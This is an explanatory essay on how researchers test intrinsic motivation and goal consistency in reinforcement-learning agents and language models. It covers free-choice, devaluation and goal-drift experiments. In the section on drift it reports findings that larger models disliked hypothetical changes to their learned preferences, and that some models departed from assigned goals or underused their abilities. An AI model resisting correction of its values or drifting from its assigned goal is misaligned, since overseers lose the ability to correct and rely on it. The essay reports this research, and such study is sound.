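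An experiment based on SDT could test for more than a resemblance. If people internalise goals better when others support their autonomy than when others control them, a machine counterpart of internalisation should show the same difference. One could train two agents to the same level of performance, one with reasons it can assess and the other with penalties alone, and then see which keeps the goal when given a chance to revise it. Ward expects a similar effect in an AI person, which might have specific reasons not to endorse its goals if people had controlled it coercively. The experiment would need an agent that can reject the reasons it is given, but the usual reinforcement learning methods don't give agents reasons.

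## Whether behaviour continues when reward stops

An agent that does something for its own sake should keep doing it after the rewards stop. Deci's free-choice test depends on this idea, and it seems easier to run on a machine than on a student because a developer can switch a reward off completely. But there are several ways to switch it off, and an agent may continue for reasons unrelated to the activity. Continuing a behaviour after its reward ends could be called reward-free stability, though this is a description, not the name of an established test.

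### What it means to remove a reward

A developer who wants to take away an agent's reward can do any of three things:

- End training. The weights then stay fixed.
- Continue training with the reward set to zero. The agent keeps learning, and it now learns that the activity brings nothing.
- Inform the agent. It reads that no reward will follow, or sees it, for instance because a lamp that used to signal rewards has gone out.

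Deci told his paid group that the money had run out, and they could still learn from experience while they worked unpaid. His procedure therefore had no equivalent to ending an artificial agent's training. He also removed only the payment, so participants could still get any enjoyment the puzzles offered.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) distinguishes changes that depend on the text a language model is currently reading from changes in its weights. A new conversation removes the text but keeps the weights, so the effects of training remain. A model that has read that it will get no reward may therefore behave differently for one conversation and return to its old behaviour in the next.

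Setting the reward to zero doesn't always end its influence on learning either. Some training procedures, including those used for the autotelic agents, store earlier experiences and replay them. Unless the developer clears that store, the agent may keep learning from old episodes in which the activity was rewarded.

Many reinforcement learning agents cannot be told that a reward will stop, because they have no input for information about future rewards. A language model can be told, but its reaction is hard to interpret because it has learned from a great deal of text about people who lose interest when the pay stops. It may respond as that text would lead one to expect, whether or not it shares the process that makes people respond that way. Schulz and Scheuber call this the extrapolation explanation.

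### A worked example

Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two options and always takes the one it values more. After each choice, it updates the value *V* of the option it took:

*V* ← *V* + 0.1 × (*r* − *V*).

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, and 0.1 is the learning rate, which determines how much each experience changes the estimate. The first option has been giving a reward of 1, so its value is 1.0. The other option's value stays at 0.3.

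If the reward drops to zero and learning continues, each trial multiplies *V* by 0.9. After 11 trials the value is 0.31, and after 12 it is 0.28, so the agent switches to the rival. If training ends instead, *V* stays at 1.0 and the agent never switches.

Now suppose that 0.4 of the original reward was a constant intrinsic bonus and only the other 0.6 disappears. After *n* trials the value is

*V* = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ,

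which falls towards 0.4 but never reaches 0.3. An agent that learns in advance that the option will pay nothing, and can recalculate its value from that, changes before the first unrewarded trial.

| What happens to the reward | Value after 12 trials | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero, learning continues | 0.28 | Changes after 12 trials |
| Training ends | 1.00 | Never changes |
| Intrinsic bonus of 0.4 remains, learning continues | 0.57 | Never changes |
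| The agent knows there will be no reward and can use this | 0 | Changes at once |

The agent with fixed weights passes the free-choice test trivially, because it would pass for any activity it had been trained to prefer, including one it had learned only for external reward. The agent with the bonus passes because it still receives the bonus.

That second pass has some meaning, since Deci was also looking for something that remained after payment stopped. But he didn't know beforehand whether his participants had it, whereas the developer added the bonus. The test also doesn't show what the remaining reward is for. A bonus of 0.4 for saving electricity would keep the agent doing the activity just as well as one for novelty.

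Persistence also depends on the alternatives. If the other option were worth 0.5, the agent with the bonus would switch to it after 18 trials. It therefore mattered that Deci's participants could read magazines instead, and a machine's score means little unless we know what else the machine could have done.

A constant bonus isn't very realistic. *Deep Intrinsically Motivated Exploration in Continuous Control* (2022) follows Barto and Şimşek in requiring an intrinsic reward to diminish as an agent repeats an action, so that the agent becomes "bored" and moves on. If the bonus in the example shrank by one percent with each trial, the option's value would drop below 0.3 after 42 trials. An agent with a well-designed curiosity reward should therefore fail a free-choice test that runs long enough.

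### The missing undermining experiment

Besides measuring persistence, Deci compared people he had paid with people he hadn't, and only the paid group's free-choice time dropped. The learner in the example can't show this effect. A copy that had only ever received the bonus would value the option at 0.4, while a copy whose external reward has stopped approaches 0.4 from above. The external reward makes the learner more inclined to choose the option for a while and then makes no difference, as the standard theories of reinforcement had implied about people.

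No published experiment seems to have tested for the undermining effect in artificial agents, though one may exist in the large literature on exploration. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites Deci's 1971 paper as one source of the field's idea of internal incentives. But the methods it covers use those incentives to help agents explore when task rewards are rare or misleading, and an engineer with that aim has little reason to give an agent a task reward and then remove it.

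The experiment would require few resources. One could train two copies of an agent on an intrinsic reward and give one of them an additional, external reward for an activity. One could then remove the external reward, let both copies continue to learn, and compare how often each chooses the activity.

Comparing a copy of an agent that received external reward with one that did not could also mislead. Suppose the intrinsic reward for an activity is 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of times the agent has done it. If external reward led the first copy to do the activity 100 times while the second did it 25 times, the intrinsic reward would be 0.1 for the first and 0.2 for the second. Once the effect of the external reward had worn off, the first copy would choose the activity less often. This would look like undermining, but the cause would be a lower intrinsic reward from extra practice, not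 a feeling of being controlled.

Schulz and Scheuber propose a useful control for research on learned helplessness, the passivity of animals that have received shocks they couldn't escape. The control copy performs the same actions and receives the same rewards as the helpless one, but only the control copy's rewards depend on what it does. A similar experiment could test undermining by giving two copies equal practice and equal rewards, but rewarding one for doing the activity and the other at unrelated times. If only boredom were at work, the two copies should not differ. Cognitive evaluation theory predicts that the copy that had to do the activity to be rewarded would show less interest in it. If the copies are simple value learners, that copy should instead choose the activity more at first, because it has learned to associate the activity with reward. Because the theories disagree so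 clearly, the experiment would be worth running even if the simple learner will most likely behave as its equation implies.

### Habit and purpose

People and other animals also continue unrewarded activities out of habit. Psychologists separate habits from purposive actions with a devaluation test:

1. A rat learns to press a lever for food.
2. The experimenter makes the food less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill.
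3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

No food arrives in the last step, so the rat can't learn then that pressing leads to food it no longer wants. If it presses less, it must be combining what it knew about the lever with what it has since learned about the food. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that a rat under goal-directed control should stop pressing, while one under habitual control should continue because the action itself hasn't been devalued. Animals usually respond less after devaluation, but *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) reports that extensively trained ones often keep responding. When experimenters disrupted the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that helps control habits, the animals' actions remained sensitive to devaluation.

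Reinforcement learning has a counterpart to this distinction. A model-free agent stores a value for pressing the lever, such as 0.9, without storing why pressing is worth that much. A model-based agent stores a prediction that pressing yields food with probability 0.9, and multiplies this by the current value of food. If the value of food falls from 1 to 0, the model-based agent's value for pressing falls to 0 immediately. The model-free agent's value falls only gradually from 0.9, as the agent repeatedly presses the lever and receives food worth 0.

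The correspondence isn't exact. An agent could pass the devaluation test without step-by-step planning, by storing how often each situation tends to follow its present one and multiplying those frequencies by the current rewards. *Predictive representations* notes that this method, called the successor representation, could account for the earlier animal results. The link between habits and stored values is also in doubt. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) describes newer accounts that explain habits by repetition alone.

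*The LoCA Regret* (2020) describes a similar test for artificial agents, using two tasks that are identical except for the reward in one part of the environment. The agent first learns one task, then experiences the changed reward, and finally gets experience from the whole environment. Most agents eventually adapt in this final phase. Regret is the performance an agent loses during that phase compared with ideal behaviour. A regret of zero means that the agent had already applied the new information to places it hadn't recently visited. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) cautions that the score shows whether a method adapts but little about how it works.

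Devaluing an outcome can show that an agent acts for it, but can't by itself show intrinsic motivation. Making a prize for solving puzzles worthless shouldn't stop someone who enjoys them, but it wouldn't stop someone who does them out of habit either. To tell the two apart, one has to devalue the activity itself. Suppose a robot plays with a ball that changes colour unpredictably, and the ball then gets stuck on blue. A robot that plays because of the surprises should lose interest, while one that plays out of habit should carry on. An agent with fixed weights and no memory will carry on in both cases unless its training covered a ball that stays blue, so its persistence looks more like habit than enjoyment.

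### How much effort an agent will make

Other animal experiments measure how hard a subject will work for a reward. In a progressive-ratio experiment, the number of responses needed for each reward keeps rising, for example from 2 to 4, 8, 16 and 32. The point where the animal gives up is called the break point. If a rat completes 16 presses for one reward but doesn't complete 32 for the next, experimenters use 16 as an index of its motivation.

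In a related design, a rat knows that one arm of a maze holds a large reward and the other a small one. The experimenter puts a barrier in front of the large reward and records how often the rat climbs over it. The experimenter can find the point at which the rat is indifferent between the two rewards by raising the barrier or shrinking the large reward until the rat prefers the small one.

These methods measure the strength of a motive, not its kind. A starving rat may have a very high break point for food, and an intrinsically motivated person may stop doing crosswords as soon as the puzzles get expensive. Learning anything about the kind of motive requires comparing how the same agent responds to increases in effort or price across different activities.

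Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, proposed such a comparison for moral behaviour. Their example is a man who volunteers at a charity to impress a date. If the charity sends the date to work elsewhere, he may stop, while another volunteer carries on and seems to have the better motive. But the second volunteer may be someone who carries on with everything, whatever it costs him. The researchers, then at Google DeepMind, therefore set two criteria for concluding that one individual behaves more morally than another:

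- It is less sensitive to rising costs when the behaviour is morally relevant.
- It still adjusts sensibly to rising costs when the behaviour is morally neutral.

They meant the criteria to apply to people and machines alike, and to separate intrinsic from instrumental motives.

### The tall agent and the short agent

Mao and colleagues tried the idea in a simulated orchard with two agents, inspired by experiments in which toddlers leave a toy to fetch something for an adult. The tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and digest all of it, but it can't tell red fruit from yellow. The short agent can reach only the shrubs, where 30 percent of its attempts to pick fruit succeed. It can digest only yellow fruit, and it can't tell a tree from a shrub.

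The tall agent can therefore feed itself, while the short agent needs help getting fruit from trees. Only the short agent can see which fruit is yellow, so it has to show which fruit it wants by trying to pick it. The researchers counted an act of help when the short agent tried and failed to take a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked and dropped it, and the short agent then ate it.

The researchers used a desert, where nothing grew, to vary how hard it was for the tall agent to help its partner. When there was a desert, red fruit grew only below it and yellow fruit only above it. The tall agent could eat either, but to help its partner it might have to leave the nearest fruit and cross the desert. The agents trained with deserts of width 0, 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 15, and were then tested with widths of 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 20. Every test width except 0 was new, and the largest were wider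 than any in training.

The tall agent's reward included the guilt term from Hughes and colleagues' inequity formula, without the envy term:

*r*′ = *r* − *β* × max(*R*ₜₐₗₗ − *R*ₛₕₒᵣₜ, 0).

*R* is a running total of an agent's rewards, in which each earlier reward shrinks by a factor of 0.975 per step. Suppose the two agents' totals are equal and the tall agent then gets a reward of 1 from a fruit. With *β* = 0.75, it loses 0.75 at that step. If neither agent eats anything more, it still loses about 0.38 27 steps later. It can avoid such losses by eating less or by helping its partner eat.

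Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, A, B and C, with *β* set to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The short agents were rewarded only for their own fruit. A consistently helped more than B as the desert widened, and C gave no help once it had widened.

The weights were fixed during these tests, but the result wasn't trivial in the way it was for the agent in the worked example. These agents had a memory, and training in deserts of many widths had taught them to adjust to whichever one they were in. C's behaviour shows that such an agent can stop doing something without further training.

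The researchers nevertheless wrote that they "cannot conclude anything yet" about the agents' moral cognition because they had measured only the first criterion. A might have been less flexible than C in general. They also doubted that the agents would pass the second. Removing the short agent would leave the tall agent's actions with no moral significance, but the researchers thought the tall agent was unlikely to understand the difference and act differently.

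Measuring the second criterion would require a neutral errand across the same desert, such as fetching a fruit that nobody needs but that earns the tall agent a reward. If A kept helping as the desert widened but gave up the errand about as early as C did, general stubbornness would be a poor explanation for the help. One would have to match the rewards carefully, because A could give up the errand early if it was worth less than helping.

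There are other reasons for caution. The researchers describe one tall agent for each value of *β*, so chance differences in training could have affected the order. The count of helpful acts also depends partly on how the short agent behaves, because each act begins with a failed attempt by that agent. Finally, the order A, B, C matches the order of the penalties that the researchers set. This is encouraging for the method, since a measure of motivation ought to recover a deliberate difference, but it doesn't reveal anything new about the agents.

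Even if an agent fully passed this test, that would not establish that it is intrinsically motivated in the psychologists' sense. Mao and colleagues use "intrinsic motivation" for a preference about others' rewards that a designer builds into the agent's own reward. In self-determination theory (SDT), helping someone in order to avoid guilt is introjected regulation, a form of extrinsic motivation, and people will make very large sacrifices to avoid guilt.

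### Preferences learned without a reward

Some researchers have avoided having to remove a task reward by never giving one. An early example is Pepper, a method that Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) describe in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*. The agent first learns to predict its surroundings. The researchers then freeze the network's weights but let the agent build up preferences from what it encounters.

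The agent derives its preferences from counts. Every category of situation starts with a count of 1, and after each episode the agent raises the counts of the categories it met. Suppose there are three categories, each encounter adds 1, and the agent meets them 8, 1 and 1 times. The counts become 9, 2 and 2, and the agent's preference for the first category is 9/13, or about 0.69. When the agent plans, it weighs reaching situations it prefers against reducing its uncertainty about the world.

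Sajid and colleagues tested whether an agent's behaviour continues without reward in a grid of frozen tiles, holes and goals from which they had removed the usual rewards. The agent soon kept to a small area when the map stayed the same. It explored more when the map changed from time to time, and most when the map changed every 20 steps. When the map changed at every step, the agent went back to satisfying its preferences and headed straight for one of two favourite locations.

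In a three-dimensional room with coloured floor tiles, the agents came to strongly prefer looking at the grey walls. If an agent started next to a wall, it stayed there. The agents behaved much like a robot that earns the most reward by facing a blank wall, a case that Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition of intrinsic reward had allowed for.

The agents kept up a behaviour without a task reward, and they had acquired the preference behind it themselves. But they preferred what they had seen most often, which resembles accounts that explain habit by repetition. When the researchers removed the accumulated counts, the agents consistently explored. The term "reward-free" also needs qualifying, because an intrinsic reward for disagreement between several predictors guided the agents while they learned to predict their surroundings.

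### Keeping an intrinsically motivated agent from getting stuck

If an intrinsic reward persists, the agent has a reason to continue, but it may continue with something useless. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls this "camping on a toy". An agent that seeks control over its surroundings could flip a switch with many settings indefinitely, because the switch gives it many predictable effects to choose from. DIAYN, which rewards an agent for skills that an observer can tell apart, has a similar flaw. An agent in a circular field could divide the field into slices, one for each skill, and earn its reward by moving a tiny distance into the right slice.

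Belikov doubts that any change to such rewards will cure the problem, and proposes changing the environment instead. He points out that people who love computer games eventually have to stop and eat. In his proposed test, agents hunt prey or look for food, and each has an energy level *e* that changes by

*e* ← *e* − (cost of the action) + (food eaten),

within fixed limits. Food earns no reward directly. But as energy falls, the agent's movements become weaker and noisier, with noise proportional to −ln(*e*/*e*ₘₐₓ) up to a cap. That factor is 0 at full energy and about 0.69 at half. An agent that is rewarded for control would therefore lose reward by going hungry, and might learn to leave the toy, eat and come back.

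The paper is a research agenda and has no results yet. Belikov plans to measure the agents' average energy, the time they spend on toys, how much of the space they cover, how low their energy gets before they set off towards prey, and how quickly they recover. He would also run the test with energy having no effect on movement, since an agent might follow prey just because moving things are interesting. This comparison is needed because an agent that hunts just as often when low energy doesn't affect its movement isn't regulating its energy.

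If the experiment works, it will produce an agent whose only rewards are intrinsic but which eats as a means to something else. In SDT's terms, the eating would be extrinsically motivated, like the bicycle ride to the tennis court. Removing the effect of hunger would then be a devaluation test, and the agent should stop eating but keep playing.

### Comparing artificial agents with flies

In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) asked which intrinsic reward makes an agent behave most like an animal with nothing in particular to do. They compared their agents with nine fruit flies from an earlier experiment. Each fly had walked on a floating ball in the dark with its head fixed in place, while researchers recorded its brain activity. Activity in one region weakly predicted whether the fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later.

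The artificial agents controlled a detailed simulation of a fly's body. Ten times a second, an agent chose among seven actions: walking forward, turning left or right, turning hard left or hard right, stopping, and grooming. Kutscher and colleagues trained 20 agents, each with a different intrinsic reward and no external one, for 50 million choices in arenas with obstacles and smells. They then froze the agents' weights and put each agent on a virtual ball, without light or smell, for nine half-hour runs.

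All 20 agents had to keep choosing actions, so it isn't significant that they continued without a reward. Their behaviour varied greatly. Nine never turned or turned in only one direction, which no fly did. The intrinsic reward had shaped these nine agents' behaviour in training but hadn't produced anything like a fly's spontaneous exploration.

DIAYN came closest overall. The researchers tried to predict the direction of each turn from the network's activity 8 to 15 seconds earlier, and separately from the agent's movement at that time. Guessing would be right half the time.

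| | Predicted from internal activity | Predicted from movement |
|---|---|---|
| Flies | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Never Give Up, a curiosity reward | 65.4% | 66.3% |

DIAYN's turns were considerably more predictable than the flies', but in both cases internal activity predicted turns about 1.1 times as well as movement did. Never Give Up was closer to the flies in each column, but its internal activity added no predictive information beyond its movements.

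DIAYN also reproduced differences between individuals. Some flies mostly turn left and others mostly right, and DIAYN's nine runs covered much of that range. The agent used one skill throughout each run, so the researchers compare its skills to different flies. An untrained network on the same schedule showed far less variety, which suggests that training on the DIAYN reward produced the variety. The analogy is limited because the experimenters' program assigned the agent a skill at the start of each run, while a fly presumably has its tendency already.

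The available actions also limit the comparison. Kutscher and colleagues built the seven actions in advance, partly from recordings of real flies, so the agents only had to learn when to use them. They acknowledge that this confines the behaviour mostly to walking on a flat surface. Other rewards might do better in an environment with more to find or handle.

A fly that explores in the dark without food or any other evident reward is a reasonable example of the behaviour Harlow and White wanted to explain, and DIAYN is now a candidate explanation of how it chooses its turns. Comparing the agent with the fly tests whether a reward formula produces fly-like behaviour and internal activity, but even a closer match wouldn't settle whether either of them finds exploring satisfying.

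## Whether an agent's goals stay the same across situations

An agent may keep doing something after its reward ends, but only in one place, or only when someone asks in a certain way. Motives normally travel better than that. Someone who cares about birds cares about them at home and on holiday. Goal consistency is the pursuit of the same aim across different situations, wordings and stretches of time. The phrase is a description, not the name of an established test, and it covers at least four things that researchers measure separately:

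- Consistency across wordings: the agent makes the same choice when someone rephrases the question or swaps the order of the options.
- Consistency across situations: the agent pursues the same aim in a new task or environment.
- Consistency over long tasks: the agent still pursues the aim after many steps.
- Consistency under redirection: the agent keeps the aim when somebody tries to talk it into another one.

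An agent whose goal stays the same may still act differently in different situations. A woman who wants to be home by six takes the train on most days and walks when there is a strike. If she went to the station during the strike, we would suspect that she was acting out of habit. A good test therefore includes situations in which the same goal requires different actions.

### Circular choices

The simplest test has the agent choose between pairs of options. Suppose it prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. No ranking of the three drinks fits these choices, which form a circular triad. If an agent's preferences cover every pair and contain no circular triads, they are transitive, and each option can be given a number, its utility, so that the agent always picks the option with the higher number.

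Three options make three pairs, so there are 2³ = 8 possible patterns of choice. Two of the eight are circular, one in each direction. An agent that tosses a coin for each pair will therefore produce circular triads 25% of the time and consistent ones 75% of the time, which makes a score of 80% much less impressive than it sounds. If *c* is the share of circular triads, a simple correction is

1 − 4*c*,

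which is 0 for coin tossing and 1 for perfect transitivity. The agent with 80% consistent triads scores only 0.2.

A perfect transitivity score can also be weak evidence of stable goals. If an experimenter always lists each pair of options alphabetically and the agent always picks the first, its choices will be perfectly transitive, but only because they follow alphabetical order. Showing each pair in both orders reveals this, because the agent's choice changes whenever the order is reversed.

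### Coherent preferences in language models

The best-known study of this kind on language models is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid impact. They asked which outcome the model would prefer, and it had to answer "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they presented the options in both orders.

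The share of circular triads fell as the models got larger, to below 1% in the largest. That is far better than chance, and about 0.96 on the corrected scale. The researchers then fitted a utility model in which the value of each outcome varies randomly around an average. The probability that a model picks *x* over *y* is

*P* = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where *μ* is an outcome's average utility, *σ*² is how much that utility varies, and Φ is the area under a bell curve up to the number in the brackets. If two outcomes have averages of 2 and 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the better one with probability Φ(1), or about 84% of the time. This formula fitted the larger models better than the smaller ones. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models and outcomes involving religions,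 animals, countries and policies. On average, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices that the researchers had held back from the fitting.

Mazeika and colleagues also checked consistency across wordings, though only in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions within long software logs. The resulting utilities correlated strongly with the originals. In a harder test, they compared the forced choices with free answers to questions such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models gave the answer with the highest utility a little over 60% of the time, so the ranking only partly predicted their free answers.

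The wide range of outcomes in the study may make the preferences look more coherent than they are. Almost any sensible ranking puts a kayak above an asteroid impact, and a list with many such easy comparisons will produce few circular triads.

The other is the treatment of order effects. Even strong models sometimes chose "A" whichever outcome it stood for. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and found that the utilities then predicted choices better. They concluded that always answering "A" is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. That may be right, but averaging would also cancel out a meaningless habit of answering "A", so the improved fit is consistent with both explanations.

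### One ranking or several

Mazeika and colleagues treat the remaining inconsistencies as random noise around a single ranking. Others doubt that a single ranking exists. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes a split between studies that treat a language model as having stable values and studies that question how stable those values are when the set-up changes.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested the noise assumption by asking seven models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life.

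Their test is stricter than counting circular triads. If a model picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, it has a deficit of 0.2, even though its choices still form a ranking. In nearly every case, the models' average deficit was larger than a single noisy ranking would produce. The deficits remained significant when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, also had circular preferences. It would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete.

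Chawla and colleagues explain this with an old result about voting. Suppose a model draws on three rankings equally often:

- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

Each of the three rankings is transitive, but A beats B in two of them, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two, so the combined choices form a cycle. When the researchers fitted a mixture of rankings, they estimated that one ranking was enough to fit Gemma 4 31B's choices in the moral dilemmas, but that about three were needed for its choices between jokes. Human answers to the moral dilemmas, pooled from many people, required between two and three.

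This is good evidence against the simplest version of the single-ranking view, but it doesn't refute the model that Mazeika and colleagues used. The stricter test assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every option, while their formula gives each outcome its own variance. Take outcomes with average utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8. Under the formula, the agent picks the best over the middle one 84% of the time, but the best over the worst only 75% of the time, because the value of the worst varies so much. The agent therefore fails the stricter test even though it has a single ranking. Under the formula, though, GPT-OSS 20B's circle could only be a chance result of the limited number of answers.

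It is also doubtful that several rankings mean several sets of values. Explaining OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations took nearly five rankings, even though those questions have correct answers and don't involve values. Gaps in the model's knowledge seem a more likely explanation there, and something similar may happen with jokes. Chawla and colleagues claim that the models choose as if they had several rankings, but make no claim about the mechanism.

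*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk et al., 2026) found large inconsistencies in six models' judgments about flights, apartments and hotels. But the models were estimating what a person wanted, such as how much she would pay, so the result has little bearing on preferences of their own.

The models' choices are therefore much more orderly than random choices, and a single ranking often predicts them well without fully explaining them. Even perfectly ordered choices would be weak evidence of intrinsic motivation, because someone who ranks job offers strictly by salary also has perfectly transitive preferences, and salary is an extrinsic reward.

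### Whether assuming a goal helps to predict behaviour

Researchers can't learn the preferences of a mouse or a robot by asking, so other measures start from behaviour. Most are based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in treating something, even a thermostat, as having beliefs and goals when doing so helps us predict what it will do.

Any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to everything else. Shimi, Campolo and Collman's *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* (2021) credits the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah with making this point. A proposed goal is therefore informative only if it predicts behaviour better than some simpler account.

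MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, on the left or the right with equal probability. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has four steps:

1. Guess what the mouse might be after, in this case the cheese.
2. Build a model of a cheese-seeking mouse that gets the cheese as often as the real one but is otherwise as random as possible.
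3. Measure how well the model predicts the real mouse, using the average logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual move.
4. Subtract the score of someone who guesses left or right at random.

The result is

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because avoiding cheese is as predictable an aim as getting it.

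MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid with a cliff. The score fell when they made the agent act more randomly. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that an agent was aiming for it.

The score depends heavily on the guess in the first step. For example, a mouse that ignores the cheese and always goes to the end of the corridor it didn't visit last time would score 0 if the guessed goal is cheese, but 0.69 if the guessed goal is the less recently visited end. A low score may therefore mean only that nobody guessed the right goal.

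The measure also describes behaviour only in the situations where it was taken, so a high score alone isn't evidence of consistency. One could test for consistency by inferring a goal from behaviour in some situations and checking whether it predicts behaviour in others. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that studying how a system responds to changes might separate true goals from ones that happen to fit, but they leave this to future work. They also warn against applying the measure to the text a language model produces. If the set of utility functions is flexible enough, any agent that acts without randomness counts as perfectly directed at its own actions.

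### How fully a model uses its abilities

A predictable agent may still be a poor performer, and poor performance can come from lack of ability or from not using the ability one has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of ability − random performance).

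In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is slightly wrong, so it should measure each block several times and average the results. To estimate the model's ability, the researchers first asked it only to work out the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of this size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated builder reached 18 cm and the model reached 17 cm, the model's goal-directedness would be 2/3.

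Everitt and colleagues tested eight models on this task and three others, which involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height. Most models did not use their full ability. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

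The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash near the top. The order was similar when Everitt and colleagues measured how persistently a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. They take this consistency as a sign that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model and fairly independent of the task.

"Intrinsic" here means belonging to the model, which is not how psychologists use the word. The result concerns how thoroughly a model pursues whatever goal its instructions give it. It is like finding that the same pupils are conscientious in maths and in history, though they may dislike both subjects. All the tasks also used the same world of blocks, and Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks in many domains. They also note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short. A model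 that stops measuring early could be following that aim consistently.

### Drift over long tasks and under pressure

Goal drift is a gradual departure from an assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by putting four language models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. They gave the model one goal, either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then sent it news articles about successful competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders to push it towards the other goal, without ever telling it to switch.

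They scored drift by comparing this with a run without pressure. If a model normally put 80% of its available budget into shares that suited its goal, and 60% under pressure, its drift was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, final drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to make money. Drift fell sharply when the instructions called the goal the model's "one and only" goal and told it to ignore the other goal.

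In another version, the model had to make money for a while as a step towards cutting emissions, and then switch to cutting them. Arike and colleagues were looking for early signs of what they call intrinsification, in which a system comes to treat a means as a permanent end. Models drifted more when the money-making phase was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, some with a money-making phase of 64 steps, though in the hardest condition it was slightly slow to sell the ones it already had. Most models were worse at selling old shares than at buying the right new ones.

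A model that keeps making money after the money has served its purpose fails the test of goal consistency, though it would do well in a test of persistence. Arike and colleagues found signs that such models are copying the pattern of what they have already done, even though they look a little like a person who has come to enjoy making money. When the researchers replaced the money-making phase with a long stretch of one repeated token, most drift scores were much lower, so the length of the text was not the main cause. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. Most of the correlations behind the copying explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

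Some of the successes may also come from models copying their earlier behaviour. A model that is only put under pressure could stick to its goal by buying the same kind of shares as before. The switching test is better because the model must change its behaviour to keep its original goal.

The results also depend on the conditions, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet can't simply be called consistent or inconsistent. It barely drifted in the switching test with the emphatic instructions and the goal of cutting emissions, but with the plain instruction to maximise profit, it was one of the two models whose drift exceeded 0.9. Arike and colleagues also noticed that emails worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, for instance by mentioning pension funds that needed the returns. A model that gave way to such an email abandoned its assigned goal, but it may have been acting on a steadier tendency to help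 people.

The researchers advise against using their simulation to compare newer models, since it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They studied only goals that came from instructions. Mazeika and colleagues studied changes to preferences that models had acquired in training, by asking how much a model would like a future in which it preferred *y* to *x* instead of *x* to *y*. Larger models disliked futures that reversed a strong preference more than smaller models did. A model that dislikes a change in a questionnaire may not resist it in practice, and Mazeika and colleagues don't claim that it would.

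### Goals that nobody assigned

An agent that drops an assigned goal may be pursuing one that nobody gave it. In an undated funding proposal on the site Manifund, an independent researcher called Loke describes a way to look for such goals. Loke runs about 45 language-model agents that keep journals and message one another, and wants to extend the measure by MacDermott and colleagues to test whether an agent pursues objectives it never received and returns to them after a disturbance. Loke plans to trace each action to something the agent was given or wrote itself, then delete the agent's own notes and run it again to see whether the behaviour disappears.

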